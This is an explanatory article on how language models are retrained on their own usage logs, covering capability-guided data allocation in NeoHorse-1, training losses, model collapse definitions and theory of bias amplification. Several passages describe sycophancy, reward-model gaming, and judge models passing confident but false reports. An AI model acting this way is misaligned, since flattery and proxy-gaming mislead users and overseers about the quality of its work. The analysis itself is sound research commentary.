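# Capability-guided data allocation and the amplification of bias by self-generated training data

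## How a model comes to learn from its own records

Capability-guided data allocation is a method of choosing what an AI model learns from next. Developers test the current version, find the kinds of tasks it does badly, and give those kinds a larger share of the next version's training examples. Many of the examples are records of earlier versions at work. The industry calls this kind of loop, in which using a system produces data that improve it, a data flywheel. Researchers disagree about whether the loop corrects a model's faults or entrenches them, partly because "bias", "collapse" and "synthetic data" each have several meanings in the literature.

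The models discussed here are mostly large language models. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) based on the tokens before it, and writes by drawing one token after another. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that answers questions and operates software tools. Records of use enter training mainly at this stage. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process as a closed cycle in which the system acquires data, selects from it, trains and evaluates, then uses the evaluation to guide the next round. Each round of this cycle is called a generation.

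### From a request to a training example

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks why the yearly total is wrong. The model opens the file with a tool, finds that the sum leaves out December, rewrites the formula and reports the fix. The user replies that the March figure has now changed. The software around the model stores a record called a trajectory, which contains the request, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results, the answer and the outcome.

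A recorded trajectory has to be processed before a model can train on it. *NeoHorse-1* (2026), a report on two small models that learned largely from such records, describes a procedure in which software first checks that every tool call has its result and that events are in causal order. The software then splits the trajectory at the user's messages, so that each example contains one request and everything the model did in response, with the earlier exchange as context. Finally, it attaches a mask that marks each token the model wrote in that turn with a 1 and everything else with a 0. Only the tokens marked 1 count in training, so the next model learns to write, for example, the repair of a mistake rather than the user's complaint about it. A trajectory can pass the structural check and still contain a wrong formula, so a verifier, which can be a program test, a person or another model,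 has to decide whether the work was good enough to imitate.

A model can also learn from a user's complaint about its answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) splits conversations into triples of history, answer and follow-up. In one example, a user demands a YES or NO on whether water is wet, the model answers YES but adds a needless clause, and the user objects. The method shows the objection to the same model and recomputes the probability of each token in the original answer. Training then lowers the probability of tokens that became less likely given the objection and raises the probability of the others. Training on about 50,000 triples from 14,000 conversations raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge model compares answers. The gains were modest, and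 the smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard prompts.

### Four ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning is imitation. The model sees the example up to some token and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. With $m_t$ for the mask and $p$ for the model's probability, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}.$$

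This expression does not distinguish good answers from bad ones, so if the incorrect formula passes the verifier, training makes it more probable.

Preference optimisation works from pairs: two answers to the same request, with a label for the better one. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the loss for a request $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ as

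$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, training favors the better of two answers even when both are poor.

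In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, a scorer grades them, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a program that, for example, runs a spreadsheet and checks the total. Where no such check exists, the scorer is often a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's comparisons of answers. Lambert calls the reward model's signal at best a proxy for what people want, and enough training on that signal will lead the model to produce answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

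Distillation passes skill from a teacher model to a student. In the simple version, the student imitates texts that the teacher wrote. When the student later writes on its own, an early mistake puts it in a position that never occurred in those texts, which leads to more mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token, so the student is corrected on the mistakes it actually makes. Lambert reports an older analysis of imitation learning in which accumulated error can grow with the square of the text's length in the simple version, but only in proportion to length with on-policy correction. He treats this as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee.

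### Whose text the model learns from

All four methods can run on text from a machine, and discussions of "synthetic data" often run together three different sources.

A model's logs contain its answers, but also information from outside the model, including people's requests, the results that tools returned and sometimes a sign of whether the task succeeded. The logs also reflect the model's habits. If it never tries a certain way of repairing a spreadsheet, its logs contain no example of that method.

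Output from other models is easy to mistake for the model's own record, but it brings different habits and perhaps greater skill. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen and Olmo models on real user conversations in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers. Their result shows that follow-up messages contain a usable signal. It is weaker evidence about a model trained on its own logs for several generations, because each of their models was correcting other models' mistakes.

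Models also learn from machine-written web text, mainly through pretraining. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the known error rates of the detection software. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, and it was higher in English than in other languages. The estimate counts pages rather than words, so a page that a person wrote and a model polished counts in full. This text usually comes without the prompt, the model's name or any record of whether it was correct, so a developer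 can filter it but can hardly trace it to a particular fault in a particular model.

Yang and colleagues instead sort data by how the model gets it, whether by curating existing text, interacting with an environment, or generating text from its own parameters. Under their scheme, a machine-written web page falls under curation. Sorting by authorship suits this question better, because a loop can amplify a model's faults only through text in which those faults recur.

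### A canteen with a short memory

A staff canteen that serves 200 lunches a day illustrates the statistical terms. The distribution is the share of customers who want each dish: 40% want pasta, 30% want curry, and smaller shares want other dishes, down to the one customer in 200 who wants the buckwheat pancake. The pancake belongs to the tail, the rare cases that small samples tend to miss. The chance that nobody orders it on a given day is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%. Distribution shift occurs when these shares change, for example because the firm moves its accountants out and its warehouse staff in, and the old menu then suits the customers poorly.

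If the cook plans each menu from the previous day's sales alone, the pancake leaves the menu after the first day without an order for it. After that nobody can order it, so the sales slips never show demand for pancakes again, even though nobody dislikes them. This is a feedback loop, because each day's menu limits the sales used to plan the next one.

Each generation of a model trains only on the newest synthetic data under the replace regime, and on all the data gathered so far under the accumulate regime. Accumulating keeps the original data in the training set, though their share of it shrinks. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) draws the same distinction. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) adds an intermediate regime, accumulate-subsample, in which all data are kept but each model trains on a sample of them.

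Schaeffer and colleagues consider replacement unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They are surely right about web text, but a company decides how long to keep its private logs and may discard them to save money or protect privacy. A flywheel can therefore either replace its old data or accumulate it, and one has to check which it does.

### Three things called bias

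Bias here means a systematic deviation that more data of the same kind will not average out, as it would noise. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference labels are noisy but low in bias, while labels from models are high in bias but low in noise.

A model that tells people how long a benefit claim will take might underestimate the wait by 20 days for the 90% of claimants who write in English and by 30 days for the 10% who write in Swahili. The average shortfall of 21 days is a statistical error, and the ten-day difference between the two groups is unequal treatment of social groups. The model may also shift its estimates towards what an anxious person hopes to hear. This is a behavioural tendency and a form of sycophancy, which Lambert defines as over-agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of truth.

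Suppose that after a generation of retraining, the shortfall is 10 days in English and 45 in Swahili. The average has dropped from 21 days to 13.5, while the gap between the groups has grown from 10 days to 35. The average can improve while the gap widens because English has nine times the weight, and a loop guided by the average will therefore favor improvements in English. Measuring each language separately would expose the gap and could lead to more Swahili examples in the next training mixture, which is the set of examples for one round and the share each kind receives.

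It would not reduce the flattery if the verifier is the claimant's satisfaction, because a soothing estimate would then count as a success in both languages. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the hidden reward of the user in the conversation, so it would train the model to agree with users who reward agreement.

### Eight meanings of model collapse

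Model collapse loosely means that models get worse when they are trained on model output over several generations. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions of the term. Several are based on population risk, the average loss over the whole distribution of real data. A model's tail risk, its average loss on rare cases, can worsen while population risk stays the same.

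A hypothetical example shows how much the definitions differ. A firm retrains a customer-service model on its own answers for 20 generations. The first model, trained only on human answers, makes 100 errors on 1,000 real questions. The fifth and all later models make 200. The last model never mentions 30 of the firm's 40 rarest products, but it still tells the popular products apart, answers common questions with as much variety as before, and invents no products.

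| Collapse means | Has the invented model collapsed? |
|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in population risk | Unclear; papers often leave "catastrophic" undefined |
| Any rise in population risk compared with training on real data alone | Yes, errors doubled |
| Population risk that grows without bound | No sign of it, errors levelled off |
| Variance that shrinks towards zero, until outputs are nearly alike | No |
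| A change in the scaling law, the relation between the amount of data and the loss | Unknown; the firm tried only one amount |
| Modes, the main clusters in the data, that vanish or blur together | No |
| Loss of the real data's tail | Yes, 30 rare products are gone |
| Output of a kind that the real data do not contain | No |

The plateau after the fifth generation cannot strictly rule out unbounded growth, either, since that definition concerns a limit no experiment reaches.

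Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because they defined model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues recount that Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) reported collapse after they retrained an image generator and its error doubled by the fifth generation, then leveled off. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) concluded from the same figure that accumulating data had avoided collapse. Alemohammad's group counted any rise in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's group required the error to keep growing.

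Reassurances about collapse need the same scrutiny. Lambert writes that developers can largely avoid the problem by mixing in human data, using varied teachers, removing duplicates and filtering hard, and that they can use synthetic data at scale without catastrophic regressions. This addresses the first row of the table better than the seventh. Schaeffer and colleagues think the popular alarm is overblown, and they do not expect population risk to diverge or rise catastrophically when synthetic data accumulate alongside real data. They do expect some of the tail of the real data distribution to disappear, though they cannot say how much or how fast, and they note that the harm often falls disproportionately on subgroups. Their forecast is about pretraining on a web where people keep writing, which is less risky than training a model on new examples that come mostly from its own logs.

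## How capability-guided data allocation works

A company that retrains a model on its own logs has to decide how many examples of each kind to use. If it keeps the logs' original proportions, the most common requests fill most of the training set, even when the model already handles them well. *NeoHorse-1*, which TokenRhythm Technologies published with university and industry partners in September 2026, proposes using test results to set the proportions instead. The developers describe their system as an initial prototype of recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system takes a growing part in improving itself.

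### What the router records

The logs come from a harness, the software that runs a model as an agent by supplying its context, carrying out its tool calls and recording the run. TokenRhythm's harness can use several models. For each user message, a router estimates how much capability the request needs and assigns it to one of four tiers. The lowest tier, C0, handles bounded, low-risk requests, C1 is the general default, C2 handles multi-step work, and C3 provides the most capability and may combine several models' answers. Operating rules can override the router, for instance after a failure or when a service is short of capacity, so the harness separately logs the router's estimate, the adjusted decision and the tier that served the request. If a request went to C3 only because C2 was unavailable, its tier doesn't show that it was hard.

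*Agentic Routing* (2026), an earlier TokenRhythm report on this router, gives the rule for choosing a single model. At step $t$, with the work in state $h_t$, the router picks the model $m$ with the lowest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\tau) + \lambda C(\tau) - \beta \rho_t \mid m, h_t\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole trajectory, $\ell$ measures how far the task falls short of success, $C$ is the cost, and $\rho_t$ is an immediate score for the step, from a program test or a judge model. The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ determine how much the cost and the immediate score count. Because $C$ covers the whole trajectory, a cheap model whose mistake forces several repairs can do worse on this objective than an expensive one. On PinchBench, a set of realistic agent tasks, the router chose among Claude Opus 4.8, GLM 5.2 and a DeepSeek model. It scored 93.14 at about 2 cents a task, while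 Opus 4.8 alone scored 94.33 at about 16 cents in the same harness.

For each decision, the logs record the information the router had, the model it chose, and what followed, including test results and cost. The logs include work by several companies' models. When a cheap model fails and a stronger one fixes the error, *Agentic Routing* proposes training on the fix. *NeoHorse-1* does not report how many of its trajectories came from each model. But its two small models could not have written the logs they first learned from, although the base models they started from may have contributed. This first round is therefore closer to distillation from several teachers than to a model learning from itself.

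### Grading and labelling the logs

The corpus contains between 100,000 and a million trajectories from the harness, plus public datasets. Software removes duplicates and any record that overlaps with the test questions, then checks the structure of each trajectory. It keeps complete trajectories whole, keeps only the parts of damaged ones that make sense on their own, and quarantines those with no usable part.

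Each surviving trajectory receives a separate verdict on each of six dimensions of quality: goal attainment, instruction adherence, tool use, consistency with the evidence, recovery from errors, and termination. Fixed rules catch clear failures, such as a missing final answer. A judge model handles cases that need interpretation and must link every finding to specific events in the trajectory. The possible verdicts are pass, warn, fail, and not evaluated, so an interrupted call to the judge never counts as a pass.

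A case in the report's appendix shows why the developers keep the six verdicts separate. Qwen3.5-9B, the open model that the larger of the two was built from, was asked to summarise one day's service tickets. It read all four files and delivered a summary, so it would probably pass on termination. But the summary gave a total of 20 tickets, while its status counts added up to 26. For one ticket, the model used the next day's status but wrote that it had excluded that update. These are failures of goal attainment and consistency with the evidence, and with a single averaged score the attempt might have passed despite them.

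The pipeline then groups neighbouring messages that share a goal and labels each group by scene, goal and outcome. In the earlier example of the yearly total that left out December, the scene is spreadsheet repair in a financial setting, the goal is a correct total with the other figures intact, and the outcome is a partial failure because the March figure changed. Scene labels come from fixed lists, with one main value and up to two secondary ones, so that developers can count and compare groups.

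### From test results to the next mixture

In each round, the developers first test the current model on a separate suite of tasks, which they group in the same way as the logs. They aggregate the results by label, quality dimension, outcome and routing tier. The resulting table of weaknesses is called the deficiency profile, and each group of tasks it measures together is called a slice. The developers then shift the next training mixture towards the weak slices while keeping broad coverage of the rest.

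The model learns to imitate only verified successes. Failures affect how many examples a slice receives, but the method adds no separate training objective for them. A failed spreadsheet repair therefore leads to more examples of successful repairs in the next mixture, if the company has them. Old and new records share the limited places in that mixture, much as in the accumulate-subsample regime.

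*NeoHorse-1* also uses the router to put the examples in order, which is easy to confuse with allocation. For each example, the router divides a total support of 1 among the four tiers, and the average tier serves as an estimate of difficulty:

$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{3} k\,\pi_k.$$

Supports of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for C0 to C3 give a score of 2.0. Training moves from lower to higher scores in three stages of roughly equal size, with some easy examples held back for the later stages. On-policy distillation follows the same progression. This ordering determines when the model sees an example, while allocation determines how often it sees examples of that kind.

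### A worked example

The developers give a formula for the difficulty score but none for the allocation. A simple rule would average each slice's share of the logs, $q_i$, with its share of the failure rates, where $p_i$ is the pass rate:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{2}q_i + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{1-p_i}{\sum_j (1-p_j)}.$$

Suppose a company has 1,000 logs in three slices, wants a mixture of 600 examples, and finds the same pass rates in the logs as in the tests.

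| Slice | Logs | Pass rate | Weight | Examples needed | Successes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.9 | 35% | 210 | 540 |
| B | 300 | 0.7 | 30% | 180 | 210 |
| C | 100 | 0.4 | 35% | 210 | 40 |

The weakest slice, C, needs 210 examples but has only 40, because it is both rare and difficult. At the same rates, the company would have to wait for 5,250 logs to collect 210 successes in C. It could instead repeat each of the 40 about five times, but this would also multiply any quirks they share. A stronger model could supply the missing 170, but those examples would reflect that model's own habits. People could also write them, but that is slow and expensive.

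The 40 successes are probably not typical of slice C either, so allocation can correct the balance between slices and still leave a severe imbalance inside one. Suppose that half of C's requests are fairly easy, with a pass rate of 0.7, and half are very hard, with a pass rate of 0.1. The company then has 35 easy successes and 5 hard ones. If it fills the quota by repetition, C receives about 184 easy examples and 26 hard ones. That is still an improvement for the hard half, which would get only about four places in a random draw of 600 from all the successes. But the 26 examples are repeats of just five trajectories, so the training data has very little variety where the model is weakest.

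The choice of formula also matters. The rule above compares failure rates, but a company could just as reasonably compare numbers of failures, which are 60, 90 and 60 in the three slices. The weights would then be about 44%, 36% and 19%, and C would need 116 examples instead of 210. Both rules shift the mixture towards C, and both fit the description in *NeoHorse-1*.

### What the developers measured

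The smaller model, with about four billion parameters (4B), improved its average score on ten benchmarks from 58.94 to 64.87. The 9B model's average rose from 65.60 to 69.04. The smaller model's card, TokenRhythm's *NeoHorse 1 4B*, lists gains on all ten benchmarks. The smallest was 0.77 points on BFCL v4, which tests function calls, and the largest was 10.50 points on VitaBench, which tests how the model handles everyday service requests. The 9B model made no progress on two benchmarks and lost 0.37 points on a third.

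More than half of the 9B model's average gain comes from VitaBench and PinchBench, and the developers ran each only once. VitaBench also uses another AI model to play the customer and judge the result. The overall improvement may well be real, but its size isn't known precisely enough to report to two decimal places.

The developers tested whether the harness logs were good training material by training the 4B base model on them and, separately, on Toucan, a public set of synthetic tool-use records. Both runs used the same curriculum, settings and random seed, with closely matched training budgets. The model averaged 70.57 on five benchmarks after training on the harness data and 64.32 after training on Toucan, a difference of 6.26 points before rounding. The developers conclude that routed interactions provide stronger and more transferable supervision.

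The base model scored 69.31 on the same five benchmarks before this training. Training on the public Toucan data lowered that score by 4.99 points and training on the harness data raised it by 1.26, so about four fifths of the gap between the two trained models is due to harm from Toucan. The harness data raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by 9.14 points, but lowered the average on the other four benchmarks by 0.7 points, including a 3.82-point drop on function calls. This comparison is good evidence against training this model on Toucan, but weak evidence that harness logs improve it.

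Another experiment added harness data in steps, starting with the highest-quality trajectories, and raised the average from 69.31 to 71.45. The released 4B model averages 74.39 on the same five benchmarks. Distillation from the teacher may explain some of the roughly three-point difference, since the scaling experiment varied only the volume of harness data, but the published results do not separate the effects of distillation and data volume.

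None of these experiments tests allocation. A test would compare two training runs of equal size, one with a data mixture that follows the deficiency profile and one without. Neither the main text nor the appendices contain such a comparison, so the evidence for allocation has to come from other groups' comparative trials. The developers also acknowledge that their results come from a single pass of the loop and that they do not yet know whether gains accumulate over several. A single pass on logs largely from other models gives little opportunity for a model's own faults to enter its training data.

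### Choosing the slices

A deficiency profile depends on where developers draw the boundaries between slices. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on an agent that operates computers through the screen, arranges tasks in a capability tree whose three levels are the application, a broad capability within it, and a particular operation. Tasks that carry information from one application to another have their own branch. Software first assigns each task to a broad capability and then looks for the matching operation below it, which reduces confusion between near-duplicates. Links connect equivalent operations in different applications, so a weakness in one application can point to a similar weakness in another.

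The Tencent team sets a target amount of data for each part of the tree. It generates more data where there is too little and gives less weight to data that are plentiful. It also tracks task length separately, because many short tasks can hide a shortage of long ones. If the agent still fails in a part that has enough data, the team suspects a fault in the task or its environment, whereas the rule in the worked example would give that part even more weight.

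The team writes automatic tests for its tasks and requires each test to reject the starting state and accept one reference solution. An audit using a language model flagged about 18% of the tests that met this requirement as not matching their instructions. Overly strict matching accounted for 40% of those faults, checks with no real content for 23%, and checks on the wrong target for 19%. The team now also checks that each test rejects a plausible but wrong solution and accepts a different correct one.

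Performance on tasks involving several applications was 15.5 points higher with tree-guided sampling than without it. The authors call this evidence correlational because they did not isolate the effect of the capability labels in a controlled experiment.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026), a framework from the Chinese technology company Baidu, groups test questions into slices by their structure: the information available, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it, and the required form of the answer. For example, a question that requires comparing two numbers in a table and returning only the larger one belongs with similar questions from any benchmark. Li, Yuan and Xu consider benchmark names too coarse for this grouping because one benchmark can mix recall with reasoning. They also consider single failures too noisy to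 establish a weakness, so they require repeated failure across similar questions.

The warning about noise matters for anyone with many slices. Suppose a company divides 2,000 tests into 400 slices of five. A slice with a true pass rate of 0.7 will pass two tests or fewer about 16% of the time. If all 400 slices were equally good, roughly 65 of them would look as weak as slice C in the worked example. Those slices would receive extra training data, and most would score better on fresh tests even if the data had done nothing. A company that compared only its weakest slices before and after training could easily mistake this improvement for successful allocation.

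Li and colleagues then translate each weak slice into a description of data that might help, change the training data accordingly and test the result. Their first case shows why the change should remain a hypothesis until it is tested. After further pretraining, a model's score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost half to 25.14. The model often produced the right answer but kept writing, because the training loss mistakenly ignored the end-of-text marker and the model was no longer learning when to stop. Correcting the loss raised the score to 66.44 with no change to the data. An allocation rule that responded only to the score would have added reasoning examples, even though the fault was in the loss.

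In the second case, the problem was the data. The model was poor at competition mathematics, and the researchers traced this to certain combinations of operations, such as counting while keeping track of constraints. They gave synthetic examples of those combinations more weight, limited how often any example could repeat, and kept the training recipe and the instruction-data budget fixed. On the 2025 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems, the number of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from two (6.67%) to eight (26.67%). On the 2026 edition, it rose from zero to eight. The result supports targeting a carefully diagnosed weakness, but the added examples did not come from logs of the model's own use.

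### Where the system's own tendencies can enter

Users affect what the logs contain before any software sorts them. A person who receives three bad Swahili translations will probably take the fourth text elsewhere. If half the users in slice C leave, the rule in the worked example still gives C about a third of the mixture, because its failure rate has not changed, but only 20 successes remain to fill that share. Automated data collection has a similar problem. *UI-Mate* notes that its agent runs favour tasks that current agents can already do and environments that are easy to set up, so it adds recordings of people doing real work.

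The labels determine which failures the profile can show. Suppose a fixed list of labels includes "translation" but does not separate languages. If 950 French requests have a pass rate of 0.9 and 50 Swahili requests have a pass rate of 0.3, the profile shows only the combined rate of 0.87, which looks healthy. *NeoHorse-1* records the source of each label and a confidence value, and it does not let the judge model overwrite facts established by fixed rules. These precautions help with wrong labels, but they do not add categories missing from the list.

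If developers use the same judge model, or a close relative, to grade both the training trajectories and the tests, its biases can enter twice. If the judge gives higher scores to long, confident reports, more of them pass into the training data. The next model writes more such reports and scores better on the tests, so the deficiency profile shows progress. Requiring evidence from the trajectory helps when a tool result contradicts the report, but a false claim that nothing in the log contradicts can still pass. TokenRhythm's argument that its loop does not poison itself relies on verdicts from the environment, so it is more convincing for program tests than for judge models.

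Program tests can distort the loop too. Suppose the true pass rate in slice C is 0.6, but an overly strict test rejects a third of the correct solutions. The measured rate is then 0.4, and the company orders more data to fix a weakness that is partly a fault in the test. Out of every 100 attempts, it also discards 20 of the 60 correct solutions, most likely the unconventional ones, so the next model learns a narrower range of approaches.

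Keeping only successes favours whatever the model already does well. In the worked example, slice C makes up 10% of the logs but only 5% of the successes. Giving slice C extra weight can restore its share of the mixture but cannot supply methods missing from the logs.

Selecting examples that a model fails on creates a different distortion, which *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes in a commercial safety classifier. The classifier caught only 42.58% of harmful messages in a new category of gambling-related requests, but it blocked 66.87% of harmless role-play prompts. The cases it got wrong or classified with low confidence were therefore mostly harmful for gambling and mostly harmless for role-play. A training batch that kept all of them had the same imbalance, and a new classifier trained on it could easily overcorrect. The developers keep every hard case but add easy ones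 for balance, taking more from whichever class, harmful or harmless, the classifier already handles well.

The deficiency profile omits any tendency that no test measures. The ten benchmarks in *NeoHorse-1* cover agent tasks, coding and instruction following, and none compares how the model treats different social groups or measures flattery. If the next model flatters its users more but completes the same tasks, its profile and the data mixture stay the same. A test for flattery would detect the change, but no step in the loop would prompt anyone to add one.

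## What theory predicts for a model trained on its own output

A tendency that no test measures can still grow or fade from one generation to the next. Researchers study these changes in models far simpler than a language model, such as a bell curve or a short table of probabilities, because they can calculate the changes exactly over any number of generations. Three mechanisms recur in this work: rare outputs disappear by chance, the verifier's preferences compound, and the learner's built-in assumptions displace what the original data showed.

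### Rare outputs disappear by chance

A model can lose a rare method by chance. If 1% of a model's spreadsheet repairs use a pivot table and the next model trains on 100 of those repairs, the chance that none of them uses one is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Under the replace regime, the loss is permanent for models that exactly copy the frequencies in their training data.

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) follows this process to its end for a model that has a separate probability for every possible output. The number of different outputs can fall but never rise, until only one is left. An output's chance of being the one left equals its share of the first sample. If pivot tables make up 1% of that sample, they have a 1% chance of becoming the only kind of repair and a 99% chance of disappearing. Their average share over many separate runs stays at 1% throughout, so the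 average does not show that every run has lost all its variety.

A bell curve loses its spread in a similar way. Suppose each generation draws $n$ numbers from the current curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Since that mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, the estimate is slightly too small on average:

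$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\sigma^2_{t+1} \mid \hat\sigma^2_t\right] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\hat\sigma^2_t.$$

With 100 numbers per generation, the expected variance falls by 1% each time and halves after about 69 generations.

Correcting this bias does not stop the collapse. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, analyse a case where the mean is known and the variance estimate is right on average. The variance still shrinks towards zero in almost every run, because the errors multiply. For example, a variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75% of its starting value. The average over all runs stays constant only because the variance grows enormously in a few of them. In the first example, where each generation also estimates the mean, the multiplying errors roughly double the loss of variance. A typical run then loses about 2% of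 its variance per generation, which halves it in about 34 generations.

Larger samples slow the process. When the task is to estimate a mean, Xu and colleagues show that each new generation adds an expected squared error inversely proportional to its sample size. With a constant sample size, the error therefore grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the sample doubles every time, the error never exceeds twice that of the first model. To keep the error bounded, the sample has to grow faster than in proportion to the generation number, so a company that collects an extra 1,000 logs each round would not collect enough.

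### The verifier's preferences compound

Suppose a model uses two styles of answer equally often, and the verifier keeps 90% of answers in the first style and 60% in the second. The first style then makes up 60% of the kept answers and the second 40%. If the next model reproduces those shares and the verifier stays the same, the ratio between the styles grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation. After five generations it is about 7.6 to 1, or 88% to 12%. This happens even though neither style was rare at the start, and drawing more samples doesn't prevent it, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited supply.

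The same process can also improve a model. If the two kinds of output are correct and incorrect formulas, and a program test keeps 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones, the share of correct formulas rises from 50% to about 96% in two generations. The equations are the same as for amplified bias, so whether the result counts as learning or as amplified bias depends on which outputs the verifier keeps more often.

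Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derive the general rule. Their starting point is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt. Users request a larger version of their favourite, and a public dataset collects those choices. In the mathematical version, each output $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, and the user chooses among the candidates with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. With very many candidates per request, the next model's distribution is

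$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}.$$

Setting $e^r$ to 0.9 and 0.6 gives the two-style example. Fewer candidates weaken the effect. With two per request, the favoured style reaches about 74% after five generations instead of 88%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that under repeated selection the average of $e^r$ rises towards its maximum and its variance falls to zero. Eventually the model produces only the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce. They also show that, in the limit of many candidates, $t$ rounds of training on selected outputs are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback with a drift penalty of $1/t$. A company that fine-tunes on the answers its users accept is therefore optimising for user approval, with a weaker drift penalty each round, even if it never trains a reward model.

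The theorem assumes that users' preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model, so the users' standard may also drift. If people come to prefer the style they see most often, the gap between 0.9 and 0.6 will widen as the loop runs.

Even without a verifier, the settings used to generate text can favour common outputs. Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that a low temperature drives a closed loop towards a few outputs. If a model chooses between two whole answers at a temperature of 0.5, each generation squares the ratio of their probabilities. A 60/40 split becomes about 69/31, then 84/16, then 96/4.

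### The learner's assumptions take over

A learner also brings assumptions to the data. Bayesian statistics represents these as a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the learner has seen any examples. Suppose every learner in a chain considers two hypotheses about how an assistant should write. A brief assistant gives short answers 80% of the time, and a thorough one gives them 20% of the time. The prior probability of the brief hypothesis is 80%. Each learner sees five answers from its predecessor, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and draws one hypothesis at random with the updated probabilities. It then uses that hypothesis to write five answers for the next learner.

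If the original data come from a thorough assistant, the first learner has about an 18% probability of being brief. That probability rises to 58% by the fifth generation and 74% by the tenth, then levels off at 80%, the value of the prior. A chain that starts from a brief assistant also settles at 80%, so the original data make no difference in the long run. Griffiths and Kalish established this drift towards the prior for iterated learning, in which each learner's output is the next learner's data. Ren and colleagues later applied the idea to language models.

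Jangjoo and colleagues obtain a related result for exponential families, a large class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. Their learner chooses the single most probable setting of its parameters $\theta$ after weighing the data against a prior $p_0$. Over many generations, the parameters settle into the distribution

$$p_{\text{st}}(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta)^{2u}\, e^{-2m D(q \,\|\, \theta)},$$

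provided that the right-hand side has a finite total. Here $u$ is 1 if the learner uses a prior and 0 if it does not, $m$ is the number of outside examples in each round, and $D$ measures how far the model is from the source $q$ of those examples. Without outside examples, $m$ is zero and only the prior remains.

In ordinary statistics, a prior matters less as data accumulate, but the amount of self-generated data does not appear in this formula, so a company cannot outweigh the prior by generating more. Jangjoo and colleagues conclude that maximum likelihood amplifies biases in the starting data, while a prior or another form of regularisation amplifies biases built into the algorithm or architecture. They caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than this theory assumes. A language model has no explicit prior over writing styles, but the tendencies it acquires in pretraining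 may act like one when developers repeatedly fine-tune it on small sets of logs.

### Keeping the original data

The strongest argument against inevitable collapse is that developers can keep their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves how much this helps in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. The first model learns from $T$ real examples, whose labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. It then produces new labels for the same inputs, again with random noise, and the next model learns from those labels.

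Under the replace regime, as Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown, the expected error of the $n$th model is

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n.$$

Under the accumulate regime, it is

$$E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

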